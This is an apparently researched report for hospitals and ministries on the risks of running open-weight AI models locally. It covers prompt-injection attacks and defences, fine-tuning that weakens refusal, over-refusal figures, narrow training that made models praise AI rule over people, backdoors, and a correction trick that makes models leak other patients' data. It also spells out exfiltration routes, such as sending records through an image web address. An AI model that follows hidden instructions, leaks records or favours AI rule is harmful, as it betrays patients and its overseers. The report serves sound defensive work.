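The open-weight models in the competition were mostly too large for an ordinary hospital server. In October 2026, Dhouib and colleagues tested three models that would fit on a single large chip. They used two public sets of simulated tasks. AgentDojo covers office work, banking, travel and chat, and AgentDyn has more open-ended tasks. They then retrained each model to behave the same way whether or not a document contained an attack. The table shows how often attacks succeeded before and after the retraining.

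| Model | AgentDojo, before | AgentDojo, after | AgentDyn, before | AgentDyn, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 39.5% | 1.0% | 53.4% | 1.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 11.7% | 0.5% | 17.6% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 5.8% | 0.9% | 4.2% | 0.1% |

Before retraining, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded against Gemma nearly seven times as often as against Qwen, so a hospital could greatly reduce its risk by choosing a different model for the same server. Nemotron's lower rate may partly reflect weaker ability rather than better resistance. It completed only 48.5% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84.5% for Gemma, and an agent that often fails at the user's task will probably often fail at the attacker's too.

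The retraining lowered Gemma's score on ordinary AgentDojo tasks by only one percentage point. An older training method stopped attacks about as well but lowered the score by seven points, partly because the model became reluctant to act on legitimate instructions in documents. An institution can retrain a model like this only if it has the weights. One of the researchers works at the French defence ministry's AI agency, the kind of institution that might want to retrain its own models.

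However, this study did not adapt its attacks to the retrained models. Adapted attacks can succeed far more often, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's jump from 11% to 81% shows, so a ministry should not assume that a determined attacker would succeed only 1% of the time.

A larger model isn't necessarily safer. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 mostly older models as agents on 40 long computing tasks, with attacks hidden in places such as files, file names and program output. Attacks succeeded 20.9% of the time against the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and 25.7% against the 32-billion-parameter version, while the larger of two Gemma 3 models did better than the smaller one. GPT-5 was hijacked in 26.3% of runs and the much smaller GPT-5-Nano in 8.4%. GPT-5 often mistook the attacker's instructions for a necessary part of the job and carried them out alongside the user's request.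 It completed the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs, so a user would often have had no reason to suspect an attack.

The software around the model also affects whether attacks succeed. Nguyen and colleagues repeated 456 successful combinations of task and attack with the same models in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI. Only 102 succeeded again. A hospital should therefore test the complete assistant it plans to use, because a score for the model alone may be very inaccurate.

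Adding explicit warnings about hidden instructions to an agent's own instructions takes almost no effort, and on a set of especially vulnerable tasks it cut the average attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%. Two ready-made safety filters, designed mainly for conversations, reduced it only to about 44%. With the warnings, GPT-4o-mini completed more of its users' tasks, but Gemma 3 12B completed 16.9 percentage points fewer.

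A filter meant to block hijacking can also keep an agent from completing the user's task. In tests by Dhouib and colleagues on AgentDojo, the filter PromptGuard 2 cut the success rate of attacks on Gemma-4-12B from 39.5% to 16.1%. But the share of attacked tasks in which the agent still did what the user wanted fell from 64.0% to 42.9%.

### Ten attack messages a year

A low success rate still adds up if attackers keep trying. If each message has a probability p of hijacking the assistant, and the assistant reads n such messages a year, the chance of at least one success is:

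1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a hospital's assistant reads ten attack messages a year, and each has a 1% chance of success against a strong model and a 20% chance against a weak one. The chance of at least one hijacking in the year is then about 10% for the strong model and 89% for the weak one. With 100 messages a year, even the strong model's chance rises to about 63%.

The formula treats each message as an independent try, so it somewhat overstates the risk. When CAISI repeated five attacks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If each try had independently had a 57% chance of success, at least one would almost certainly have worked, so some attacks must fail almost every time against a given model. But attackers can learn from failures, which would raise the risk.

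The hospital's loss also depends on what a hijacked assistant can do. Suppose that a hijacking costs €500,000 if the assistant can send patient files to anyone, and €5,000 if it can't send anything outside and merely spoils some work. Over a year, the strong model would be hijacked 0.1 times on average and the weak one twice, which gives these expected losses:

| Model | Can send files outside | Cannot send anything outside |
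|---|---|---|
| Strong (1% per message) | €50,000 | €500 |
| Weak (20% per message) | €1,000,000 | €10,000 |

The weak model without permission to send files costs the hospital a fifth as much as the strong model with that permission. A hospital that lets its assistant send files freely has good reason to pay for the strong model, but it would gain more by removing the permission.

This result holds only if the work spoiled by a hijacking that sends nothing outside costs less than €25,000 on average. Above that, the restricted weak model would be worse than the unrestricted strong one. A mistaken diagnosis could easily cost that much, so the argument for a weak model with few permissions is stronger for sorting mail than for advising doctors.

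### Limiting what the assistant may do

Until models can reliably detect and refuse hidden instructions, Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* recommends that an agent have at most two of these three properties in any one session: it processes untrustworthy text, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate with the outside.

The hospital's mail assistant reads messages from outside the hospital, has access to patient files, and can send email and change records. The hospital could stop it from sending anything or changing records, so that it only summarises messages for the secretary. Alternatively, the hospital could deny it access to patient files and let it answer questions about opening hours. An assistant that needs both patient files and the ability to send email should read only text written by staff, which rules out most of the mail.

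Removing an assistant's ability to send information is harder than it sounds. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) describes a software developer whose assistant, OpenClaw, answers customers' emails. A malicious customer hides instructions in an attachment in order to steal other customers' records. The researchers combined expert judgements of likelihood and impact to rate the risk 9, or "very high".

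They then considered running the assistant's commands in a sealed container with no network connection, but the risk stayed at 9. The tool that sent messages ran outside the container, so the assistant could still email the records to the attacker. It could also put them in the web address of an image in its reply. When the developer's chat program automatically tried to load the image, it would send the records to the attacker's server.

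A list of permitted email recipients and a program that removes suspicious web addresses from the assistant's replies together lowered the risk to 3, or "moderate", although the hidden instructions were still as likely to fool the model. Separately, giving the assistant read-only access to the booking database lowered the risk of damaged records from 6 to 3. Read-only access also protects the developer when an assistant makes a mistake with no attacker involved.

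A list of permitted recipients would help a hospital less, because the list would have to include patients and the attacker may be one of them. The hospital can instead limit the assistant to the file of the patient who wrote, so that a hijacked assistant has no one else's records to send. If the assistant needs wider access, a staff member should check each outgoing message and its attachments directly before approving it, because a hijacked assistant may describe them falsely.

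None of these limits requires a local model. A hospital can deny a provider-run model access to the mail server just as easily, because the hospital's own software usually carries out the model's commands. If the provider supplies the whole assistant, though, the hospital can set only the limits that the provider offers.

### Cutting the server off from the internet

A hospital can run a local model on a network with no internet connection, whereas a provider-run model needs at least a connection to the provider. Isolation blocks the simplest forms of data theft, such as uploading files to an attacker's website. It also prevents attackers from receiving a reply that would show whether an attempt worked.

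But documents still reach an isolated network. A referral letter on a memory stick can contain the same hidden instructions as an email, and the model will read them the same way. If the assistant can change files on the network, an attacker's instructions can make it delete them or move an urgent referral to the bottom of a list without any help from outside.

Information can also leave an isolated network through ordinary work. A clerk may copy the assistant's summary into an email without removing details that the attacker told the assistant to include. The assistant might also copy the hidden instructions into a patient's record, where an agent on another network could read them after the nightly data transfer. That agent may well have an internet connection. The hospital therefore has to check what leaves the isolated network and treat anything the assistant writes after reading outside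 documents as untrustworthy.

Isolation is most valuable to an institution that mainly fears theft, such as a defence ministry with secret files. Such an institution could reasonably prefer a weak model on an isolated network to a strong one that can reach the internet. A hospital that uses a model to summarise referral letters also has to worry about false summaries, which isolation does not prevent, so a doctor still has to check each summary against the original letter before acting on the summary.

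## How fine-tuning weakens safety training

A hospital that has a model's weights can retrain the model to resist hidden instructions, as researchers did with Gemma-4-12B. But most institutions that retrain a model do so to make it better at their own work, and this fine-tuning can unintentionally weaken the model's refusal of harmful requests.

A hospital may fine-tune a model to write letters in its own style, a court to use correct legal terms, and a ministry to work in a language that the original model writes badly. This often helps, and *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025) reports that fine-tuning generally improves scores on medical tests. Institutions with small local models may benefit most, since their models have the most room to improve.

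### What the training rewards

Fine-tuning uses pairs of requests and good answers, such as a patient's record and the letter a doctor wrote from it. Training adjusts the weights so that the model gives those answers a higher probability. It does this by reducing a quantity called the loss, which Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, define in a form equivalent to this:

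L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log p(y | x, θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, N is the number of pairs, x is a request, y is the answer in the training data, and p is the probability the model gives to that answer. Each word of the doctor's letter adds to the loss. A word adds 0.69 if the model gives it a probability of 0.5, but only 0.11 if the probability is 0.9.

This formula has no term for refusal. If the data consist only of letters, a model that still refuses to explain how to poison someone can have the same loss as one that explains it. Every example also shows the model answering, so training may make it more likely to answer requests in general.

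To measure the damage, researchers put a set of harmful requests to the model before and after training and calculate the attack success rate:

ASR(θ) = (1/|H|) Σ u(x)

H is the set of harmful requests and |H| is their number. For each request x, u(x) is 1 if a judge, usually another AI model, rates the answer unsafe, and 0 if not. In many of these experiments, the "attack" is a plain harmful request without a jailbreak, so a higher rate means the model has become less likely to refuse.

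### Harmless data can weaken refusal

In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning a model on harmless data can weaken its safety training. Many people had assumed that only harmful examples could do this. Qi and colleagues suggested that the model might forget its safety training, or that its training to be helpful might compete with its training to refuse.

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, tested this on eight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, sizes that a hospital could run on one server. They fine-tuned the models on five harmless English datasets and repeated each run with three random seeds, producing 138 fine-tuned models. Most runs used 1,600 examples and LoRA, a method that needs less compute because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original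 ones unchanged.

Refusal counted as weakened if the share of harmful requests a model answered rose by at least 10 percentage points. This happened in 84 of the 138 models, and the kind of data made a large difference. The table covers the LoRA runs on seven of the models, with 21 runs for each dataset.

| Training data | Runs that weakened refusal | Median rise in harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
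| Alpaca (general instructions) | 21 of 21 | 22 points |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 18 of 21 | 22 points |
| Code-Alpaca (programming instructions) | 15 of 21 | 15 points |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 3 of 21 | A few points at most |
| MedQA (medical exam questions) | 0 of 21 | A few points at most |

Llama 3.1 8B originally answered 0.7% of the harmful requests. After LoRA training on any of the three instruction datasets, it answered 34% to 59%, but after training on mathematics or medical exams, it answered no more than 1.4%. Asked how to rob a bank, the version trained on Alpaca began with a numbered plan, while the version trained on mathematics refused. Retraining all of Llama's weights on the instruction data raised the share of harmful requests it answered to between 54% and 84%.

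The exceptions are hard to predict. All three mathematics runs that weakened refusal used OLMo-2-13B. Retraining the same model on the same data with a different random seed shifted the result by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. A team that trains a model twice can therefore get one version that refuses reliably and another that doesn't.

Fine-tuning on medical exam questions isn't reliably safe either. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), the same Llama model refused only 62% to 67% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on MedQA. The format of the training answers could explain the conflict with Cao and colleagues' findings. *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs* (2025), which covers medical, programming and science data, found that reformatting the answers was enough to improve or worsen a model's safety after training.

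A discharge letter is longer and freer in form than an exam answer, so a hospital that trains a model on a few thousand old letters should expect results closer to those from general instructions. Cao and colleagues didn't test letters, though.

### What changes inside the model

A model that refuses less may no longer represent the difference between harmful and harmless requests, as the forgetting explanation suggests, or it may still represent the difference but answer anyway. The refusal rate alone can't show which is happening, so Cao and colleagues used probes, simple classifiers that take as input a model's internal numbers while it processes a request. They trained the probes on each original model and then applied them unchanged to its fine-tuned versions.

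At the end of the request, the probes ranked a harmful request above a harmless one more than 99.8% of the time in all 138 models, even those that answered most harmful requests. The change appeared slightly later, at the last marker the model processes before answering. There, the probes missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in models with weakened refusal, compared with at most 3% at the end of the request.

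Probes could still separate harmful requests from harmless ones in these models. But a probe shows only that information is present, and Cao and colleagues do not claim that the change before the answer causes the loss of refusal. Their probes performed worse on requests from unfamiliar sources, where models with weakened refusal kept a median of 84% of the original separation at the end of the request.

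Guo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They fine-tuned all the weights of Llama 3.1 8B on 100 Alpaca examples, which raised the success rate of attacks on it from 6.2% to 75.4%. In a version of Llama with extra safety training, they tracked the internal signals for refusing and complying as the model processed a harmful request. After fine-tuning, the refusal signal still grew, but the compliance signal grew earlier and ended up stronger.

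Guo and colleagues also made fine-tuned models begin every answer with an apology. In one version, this reduced the attack success rate from 59.6% to 2.1% without further training, so the model could still refuse once its answer had started that way. They conclude that fine-tuning disrupts the link between representing a request as harmful and refusing it.

That route seems unusually fragile. After the 100 examples, the refusal mechanism in part of the model's last layer became 11.2 times as sensitive to small changes in the weights. A comparable measure for science questions rose by a factor of only 1.2. This may explain why refusal collapsed while Llama's accuracy on a science test fell less steeply, from 90.9% to 77.4%.

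The two groups disagree about where the damage happens, and the evidence looks better for an origin before the last layer. Guo and colleagues point to the last layer because replacing its internal state with that of the original model restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing. But the last layer's state determines the next word almost completely, so damage from any earlier layer would also pass through it. Cao and colleagues saw the models diverge from the middle layers onwards. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also traced a weakened refusal signal in a medical version of Llama 2 to layers before the one they examined.

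In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked model weights during fine-tuning and found that harmless data gradually moved them in the same direction as harmful data would. In Qwen3 8B, a safety score fell only from about 5 to 4 while the weights moved fastest, then dropped below 1 as the movement slowed. Cao and colleagues found that most of the internal change had occurred after 25 of 200 training steps, when the rate of harmful answers had risen by less than half of its eventual increase. A good safety result early in training therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will still refuse harmful requests at the end.

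This gradual movement of the weights could be what disrupts the route to refusal. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues, 2025) reports a different cause, which is that refusal and factual accuracy depend partly on the same components of Llama 3 8B. Adjusting the model's internal signals to make it more truthful raised its score on a truthfulness test from 14.4% to 20.2%, but also raised the attack success rate on one set of harmful requests from 0.8% to 27.9%. A smaller adjustment raised the truthfulness score to 15.6% and the attack success rate to only 2.2%. If ordinary fine-tuning has the same effect, a hospital that trains its model to invent fewer facts could also weaken refusal.

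### Which examples do the most damage

Some harmless training examples are much riskier than others. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that the riskiest are requests that the original model tends to refuse. Training on helpful answers to these requests teaches the model to answer where it used to refuse, and this change can carry over to harmful requests. It carried over much less when the model could learn a narrow exception instead.

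To test this, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on four sets of 100 harmless examples. The sets had the same answers but different requests, of which the original model refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88%. After training, a judge rated the model's answers to harmful requests from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit help). The average ratings were 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03, rising with the share of training requests the original model had refused.

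A larger set of such examples raised the rating to 2.82, compared with 4.64 for openly harmful training data. A content filter flagged nothing in the larger set, so screening it for harmful text would not have revealed the danger.

This matters most to institutions whose models refuse legitimate work, such as a court whose Llama model refuses to process criminal judgments. Fine-tuning the model on good summaries of the refused paragraphs to stop the refusals would mean training it on the kind of harmless requests that weaken safety training most. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 hardly ever refused such text, so the court would do better to switch models. A poison centre or police force has the same reason to try other models first.

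Wang, Hu and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ordinary Alpaca data did almost no harm, with a rating of 1.13 for Llama 3.1 8B, whereas Cao and Guo and their colleagues found large effects. Wang, Hu and colleagues used a cleaned version of the dataset, and the groups also trained and measured their models differently. None of these figures alone can reliably predict the effect of fine-tuning on a hospital's own data.

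Wang, Zhang and colleagues gave every training example a risk score based on how far it would push the weights in the dangerous direction. They sorted the Dolly dataset by score, drew five groups of 1,000 examples, and trained a separate copy of Qwen3 8B on each. From the riskiest group to the safest, the attack success rates were 71.3%, 29.5%, 10.2%, 7.3% and 2.6%. Scores for the Alpaca dataset, calculated on the 8-billion-parameter model, also worked for a 32-billion-parameter model, where the rate fell from 28.9% for the riskiest group to 2.0% for the safest.

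Guo and colleagues are less hopeful about choosing examples. When they fine-tuned on the 100 Alpaca examples rated least in conflict with safety, the attack success rate still ended up between 53% and 71%. However, they rated the examples with two older methods that both sorted examples poorly in Wang, Zhang and colleagues' tests. They also retrained all the weights, while Wang, Zhang and colleagues mostly used LoRA. Careful selection probably helps more than Guo and colleagues found, at least with LoRA.

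Calculating these scores takes specialists, who must first train comparison versions of the model. A simpler option is a ready-made model that rates how safe each example looks. Across the same tests, it separated the riskiest group from the safest by an average of 43.8 points, compared with 49.9 for the new method, averaged over its two versions. However, it often put the groups in between in the wrong order. A hospital could use such a model to find and drop its most suspicious examples, but the experiments didn't test how much safety that would preserve.

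### Medical, legal and financial models

Many institutions will download a model that someone else has already fine-tuned for their field. They can learn little about its safety from a medical label. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 1,100 dangerous medical requests, on subjects such as overdoses, covert poisoning and drug interactions. Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of them, compared with 61.2% for UltraMedical, a medical version of it, and 4.8% for another medical version.

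By contrast, *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) found no significant overall difference in safety between 14 medical models and general models from the same families. The study gave the models 270 harmful orders for hospital robots, such as ignoring an emergency alarm. Only seven of the medical models did better than their general counterparts.

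UltraMedical was among the models that did better, which seems to contradict Li and colleagues. But the Llama models in the robot test broke medical ethics in 80.7% of cases on average, so fine-tuning could reduce their refusals far less than in the test by Li and colleagues, where the original Llama refused almost everything.

*JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models with Japanese conversations that gradually became unethical, and scored the answers from 1 to 10 (safest). The general model Qwen3 scored 5.60 with 8 billion parameters and 6.40 with 32 billion. Medical models built from these two versions scored 4.50 and 4.85, so the score fell more for the larger model.

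These results show how medical training affects a model used in Japanese, but not what happens when a government trains a model to write better Japanese, Greek or Indonesian. Cao and colleagues used five datasets, all in English. Many national models are adapted from Llama, one of the models whose refusal weakened most in their study, so a ministry should ask the developers for safety tests in its own language.

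Chhabra and colleagues also tested legal and financial models, all built on older versions of Llama and Gemma. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests each fine-tuned model answered, and the effect of a repair that restores the original model's refusal signal without retraining.

| Fine-tuned model | General requests | Requests in its own field | Own field, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
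| Llama 2, medical | 0.0 | 28.8 | 11.6 |
| Llama 2, law | 0.0 | 17.0 | 6.5 |
| Llama 2, finance | 0.0 | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| Gemma 2, medical | 1.0 | 20.0 | 5.4 |
| Gemma 2, finance | 21.0 | 71.8 | 7.0 |

The original models' scores are missing, so it's unclear how much of the problem came from fine-tuning. But the figures do show that a general safety test can miss problems in a model's specialty. The legal version of Llama 2 answered none of the general harmful requests but 17% of the harmful requests about law, so a court that checked only the general ones would have approved it.

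### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning can also change how a model behaves when nobody makes a harmful request. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write computer code with security flaws without telling the user. Some of the models then gave dangerous advice or praised the idea of AI ruling over people in conversations unrelated to code. GPT-4o did this about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions. The effect disappeared when the training requests included an explanation that the flawed code was for a security class.

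Later that year, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues reproduced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice, even in a model with only half a billion parameters. The medical result is the most relevant to a hospital, but almost all the training data in these experiments was bad. A few outdated letters among thousands are unlikely to have the same effect. The risk is greater if the same serious error recurs throughout an archive, for example because a clinic gave wrong advice for years, so a doctor should read a sample of the letters before anyone trains a model on them.

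### What a small team can do

#### Supplying documents instead of training

The simplest protection is not to fine-tune. A hospital can store its guidelines and a few example letters in a searchable collection and have software add the relevant ones to each prompt. This leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it keeps its refusal training. Longer prompts take more memory and time, and the letters the model writes may be less consistent in style than after fine-tuning.

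This method also has risks. A document can carry hidden instructions, and added text can change how often a model refuses. One truthful sentence about a court had this effect on Llama. But a team can try the method for a week and abandon it without having changed the model. If three good examples in the prompt produce acceptable letters, the hospital doesn't need to fine-tune the model.

#### Limiting what training can change

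If the hospital does need to fine-tune, LoRA is usually safer than retraining all the weights. Guo and colleagues compared the two methods using different numbers of Alpaca examples. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

| Model and method | Before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, all weights | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA | 6.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 |
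| Qwen2.5 7B, all weights | 7.3 | 63.6 | 57.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, LoRA | 7.3 | 4.5 | 9.1 |

LoRA also preserved much more of the models' general ability. After 5,000 training examples, Llama's score on a broad knowledge exam fell from 68.6% to 65.3% with LoRA and to 28.0% with full retraining. But LoRA protected refusals less as the number of examples grew, at least for Llama, and most of the damaged models in the study by Cao and colleagues had also used LoRA. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on thousands of letters therefore can't rely on LoRA alone to preserve refusals.

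LoRA also helps an institution with several tools because the additional weights can stay in a separate file, which the server can load for letters and leave out for everything else. Weaker refusal does little harm in a tool that only doctors use to summarise records, but it becomes dangerous if someone later connects the same fine-tuned model to a chatbot for patients.

More specialised methods protect refusal better. *RefusalGuard* restricts how training can change the parts of the model involved in refusal. After training on general instructions, Llama 3.1 8B refused about 95% of harmful requests with this method and 61% to 66% with ordinary LoRA. Its score on the task itself was slightly lower with *RefusalGuard*. The repair by Chhabra and colleagues raised false refusals by only 0.2 percentage points on average, but it needs separate settings for each model. A hospital IT department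 would probably need outside help to use either method.

#### Adding safety examples

A non-specialist can more easily add safety examples, which pair harmful requests with refusals. Guo and colleagues found that after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples had weakened a model's safety training, a short second round of training on ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0%. After fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough. A pharmacist and a nurse could probably write 50 in a day.

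Guo and colleagues tried both orders with Llama and found that extra safety training worked less well before the harmless examples than after them. After 256 safety examples, the attack success rate was 0%, but 100 harmless examples then raised it to 85.7%, higher than without the extra safety training. Even with 10,000 safety examples first, the rate was 59.6% after the harmless examples. The hospital should therefore add its safety examples at the end, and again after every later round of fine-tuning.

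In most cases this recovery barely changed scores on tests of knowledge and reading, though one version of Llama lost 10.6 points on a reading test. These tests don't measure over-refusal, and a model just trained to refuse may reject a toxicologist's legitimate questions. Training it on helpful answers to difficult but legitimate questions might correct that, but these examples can also weaken refusal of harmful requests, so the team has to check for both over-refusal and weakened refusal.

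A written warning to the model is even easier to add but does much less. Nakao and Takemoto told the 17 least safe models in their study to act responsibly, which lowered their average rate of ethical violations only from 90.1% to 84.6%. With the warning, one medical model, MedGemma 4B, refused 96.3% of harmless orders, up from 7.0%.

#### Retesting

Whatever method it chooses, the team should test the original and fine-tuned models on the same requests. These should include harmful requests in the institution's field and language, as well as legitimate requests that sound alarming, with enough of both to detect a real change. Every new version needs its own test, even if the training data are the same, because the random seed alone can change the result.

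These studies measured refusal, which is weak evidence of resistance to hidden instructions. A hospital whose assistant reads outside mail has to test that resistance separately after fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning does not change a filter that runs as a separate program, so a public chatbot should keep one. Li and colleagues found that such filters stopped some unsafe medical answers but often blocked answers without directing the person to safe help.

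### Deliberate removal and the outside attacker

People can also remove safety training on purpose. NTIA's *Public Safety*, an analysis by the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, warns that anyone with access to a model's weights can strip out its safety features, and that this takes far less money and skill than training a new model. But a hospital that installs a model already on the internet adds almost no risk to the public, because criminals can download the same weights. If the model is very dangerous, the maker's decision to publish it added the risk.

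This changes if the institution releases a new model. A hospital that publishes its fine-tuned model may release a version that refuses harmful requests less reliably and has more medical knowledge than the original, and the model might repeat passages from the letters it was trained on. A thief who copied the weights from the hospital's server would get the same model. A government that pays for a new open-weight model and publishes it also has to count the misuse that follows, because that model would not otherwise exist.

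A hospital can avoid most of this by keeping its fine-tuned weights private and guarding them as carefully as the records it used for training. The remaining risks come from people who can change the model on its server and from the original copy it downloads.

### Insiders and altered copies

An administrator with access to the server could replace the approved model with one that refuses nothing. The danger would depend on which hospital systems the model is connected to, just as the danger from any dishonest employee depends on what they can access. Other employees would also use the replacement without knowing that the model had changed.

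The hospital can make such a change harder to hide. When it approves a model, it can record a checksum, a short code calculated from the model's files. If anyone alters the files, the code changes. Each time the server starts, software can recalculate the code and compare it with the recorded one. The hospital can also require two people to approve any replacement. The person who maintains the server should not also control the recorded checksum or the log of changes.

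An honest technician can also install an altered model by mistake. Download sites offer many modified copies of popular models, often with similar names. Someone who needs a version small enough for the hospital's server may pick a stranger's quantized copy without noticing that the stranger also removed the safety training. NTIA points out that outsiders can hardly monitor changes to a downloaded model unless whoever made them publishes the result. Even when a modified model is published, the description posted with it may be incomplete.

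Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the person doing it means no harm. A hospital that replaced Llama 3.1 8B with UltraMedical, whose name suggests that it is better suited to a hospital, would have gone from 1.6% unsafe answers to 61.2% on the test by Li and colleagues.

Testing before use should reveal a difference that large, but it may miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. Testers are unlikely to include the trigger by chance, so the source of the files matters as much as the test results. The hospital should download the weights from the maker's account, compare the checksum with the one the maker publishes, and do any quantization itself. A matching checksum proves only that the hospital has the maker's version, so the hospital's copy will include any fault the maker left in the model.

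## Testing, monitoring and repairing a model without its maker

A company that sells access to a model looks for faults before release, watches for them afterwards and repairs the ones it finds. A hospital that runs a downloaded model takes over this work and must also secure the server. The hospital knows its own patients, staff and documents far better than a provider does, but it has less time to search for faults and will come across fewer of them.

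### What makers test before release

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, several private organisations and its own staff had red-teamed Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total. None found a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of hacking help. According to the cybersecurity news site SC Media, a public bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding faults, drew about 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours. It produced two jailbreaks, each of which worked only on a particular task. Amazon's researchers still found another narrow jailbreak.

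According to CAISI, Z.ai published no results on GLM-5.2's safeguards, its resistance to hijacking or its hacking ability. Z.ai may have tested more than it published, but CAISI's own assessment came out three weeks after the model, so a ministry that installed GLM-5.2 on the first day would have had no published safety results to consult.

The contrast is less stark for a hospital than it looks, because the published results for Fable 5 concentrate on hacking and don't show how often the model leaves an allergy out of a letter. Anthropic's system card for the model, which reports its test results, calls breaking the hacking safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". A hospital planning a chatbot for patients would learn less from 100,000 hacking attempts than from the card's finding that some of the model's responses to users who discussed suicide and self-harm were worse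 than those of earlier models.

Some developers of national models publish detailed test results, including unflattering ones. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on Switzerland's open models, shows that the version with 8 billion parameters complied with only 1.3% of plain harmful requests, but with 31.5% when testers used jailbreaks written by people. The developers say that the main protection against misuse is the models' limited ability, rather than their safety training. On a set of difficult but mostly harmless requests, the same model's refusal rate rose from 3.6% early in its later training to 81.5% at release. Some of those requests deserve a refusal, so not every refusal is an error, but the model might also refuse legitimate questions from a poison centre.

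The Swiss developers also manually examined each release candidate in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian. The models consistently warned users about harmful health advice, except in Serbian. Three outside organisations had early access: the security company Orange Cyberdefense, the defence ministry's Cyber-Defence Campus, and Spiez Laboratory, which assessed the help the models could give with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The developers also gave outside testers copies with the refusal training removed, since anyone can remove it from an open-weight model.

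*PLLuM* (2025), a report on Poland's national models, describes a 7-billion-parameter model that the developers trained from scratch. It wrote grammatical Polish but made a lot up, and it did much worse in their tests than other models of similar size, so they concentrated on adapting existing open models. A ministry that judged this model by the quality of its Polish could easily have trusted it too much.

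### A leak that the maker's tests missed

Even a maker that tests openly may not test for the risks that worry a hospital most. The Apertus report lists privacy as "mitigated by design" because the developers removed personal data from the training text. This makes the model less likely to repeat private information from its training data, but it does not protect the patient records that a hospital puts in the prompt.

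*Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (Otroshi Shahreza, 2026) tested that second danger in five invented settings, including a hospital's patient portal, a tax office and a health insurer. The model's instructions contained the records of three fictional people and a rule to disclose personal data only to the person concerned. A logged-in user gave a wrong social security number or diagnosis for somebody else and asked the model to correct it.

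The table shows how often each model disclosed the other person's data, in per cent. In the last column, the instructions also forbade the model to confirm, correct or complete details about other people.

| Model | Plain request | Request for a correction | Correction, with the stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 26 | 96 | 93 |
| Apertus 70B | 4 | 95 | 88 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0 | 66 | 21 |
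| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A tester who tried only the plain request would have found the larger Apertus model fairly safe. But a trick that required no technical skill worked in all six languages tested, from English to Romansh.

Gemma 4 resisted the trick, but it could still leak information. When users asked whether the other person was born before them, the 31-billion-parameter version answered correctly 96% of the time. Its one-word answers contained no name or number, so a filter that searches for identifiers would have missed them.

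The model was the only safeguard in these tests. A hospital can avoid the leak by having its software load only the logged-in patient's record, so that the prompt contains nobody else's data. This takes little work, but the hospital has to know it is necessary, and many IT departments would probably have trusted a clearly worded rule instead.

### What 300 clean tests show

Suppose a hospital tests its own model on 300 cases and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the cases are independent, the probability of this result is:

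(1 − p)³⁰⁰

A model that fails 1% of the time would pass all 300 tests only about 4.9% of the time. If the hospital's model passes them all, the hospital can therefore say with 95% confidence that the model's failure rate is below about 1%. For n tests with no failures, the limit is about 3/n.

At 10,000 letters a year, a failure rate just under 1% still means almost 100 bad letters. To show that there are fewer than about ten, the hospital would need 3,000 tests without a failure. At three minutes each, these would take a doctor 150 hours, which the hospital could manage once but not after every small change. For failures that could kill someone, even one in a thousand may be too many, and no hospital can check enough letters by hand to show that the rate is much lower.

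The calculation also assumes that the test cases resemble the real work. Testing a model on three hundred rewordings of one question about painkillers shows little about how it handles letters for newborns. Attackers also look for requests that make the model fail, rather than choosing them at random. Finding no failures on ordinary letters therefore gives no upper bound on how often a deliberate attack would succeed.

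Small samples also hide changes. If an update raises a model's failure rate from 0.1% to 0.8%, the new version has about a 9% chance of passing all 300 tests. If the old version passed them all too, the hospital would record the same perfect score for two models whose failure rates differ eightfold. It can detect smaller changes by giving both versions the same difficult cases, including every case an earlier version got wrong.

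### Why a new version needs new tests

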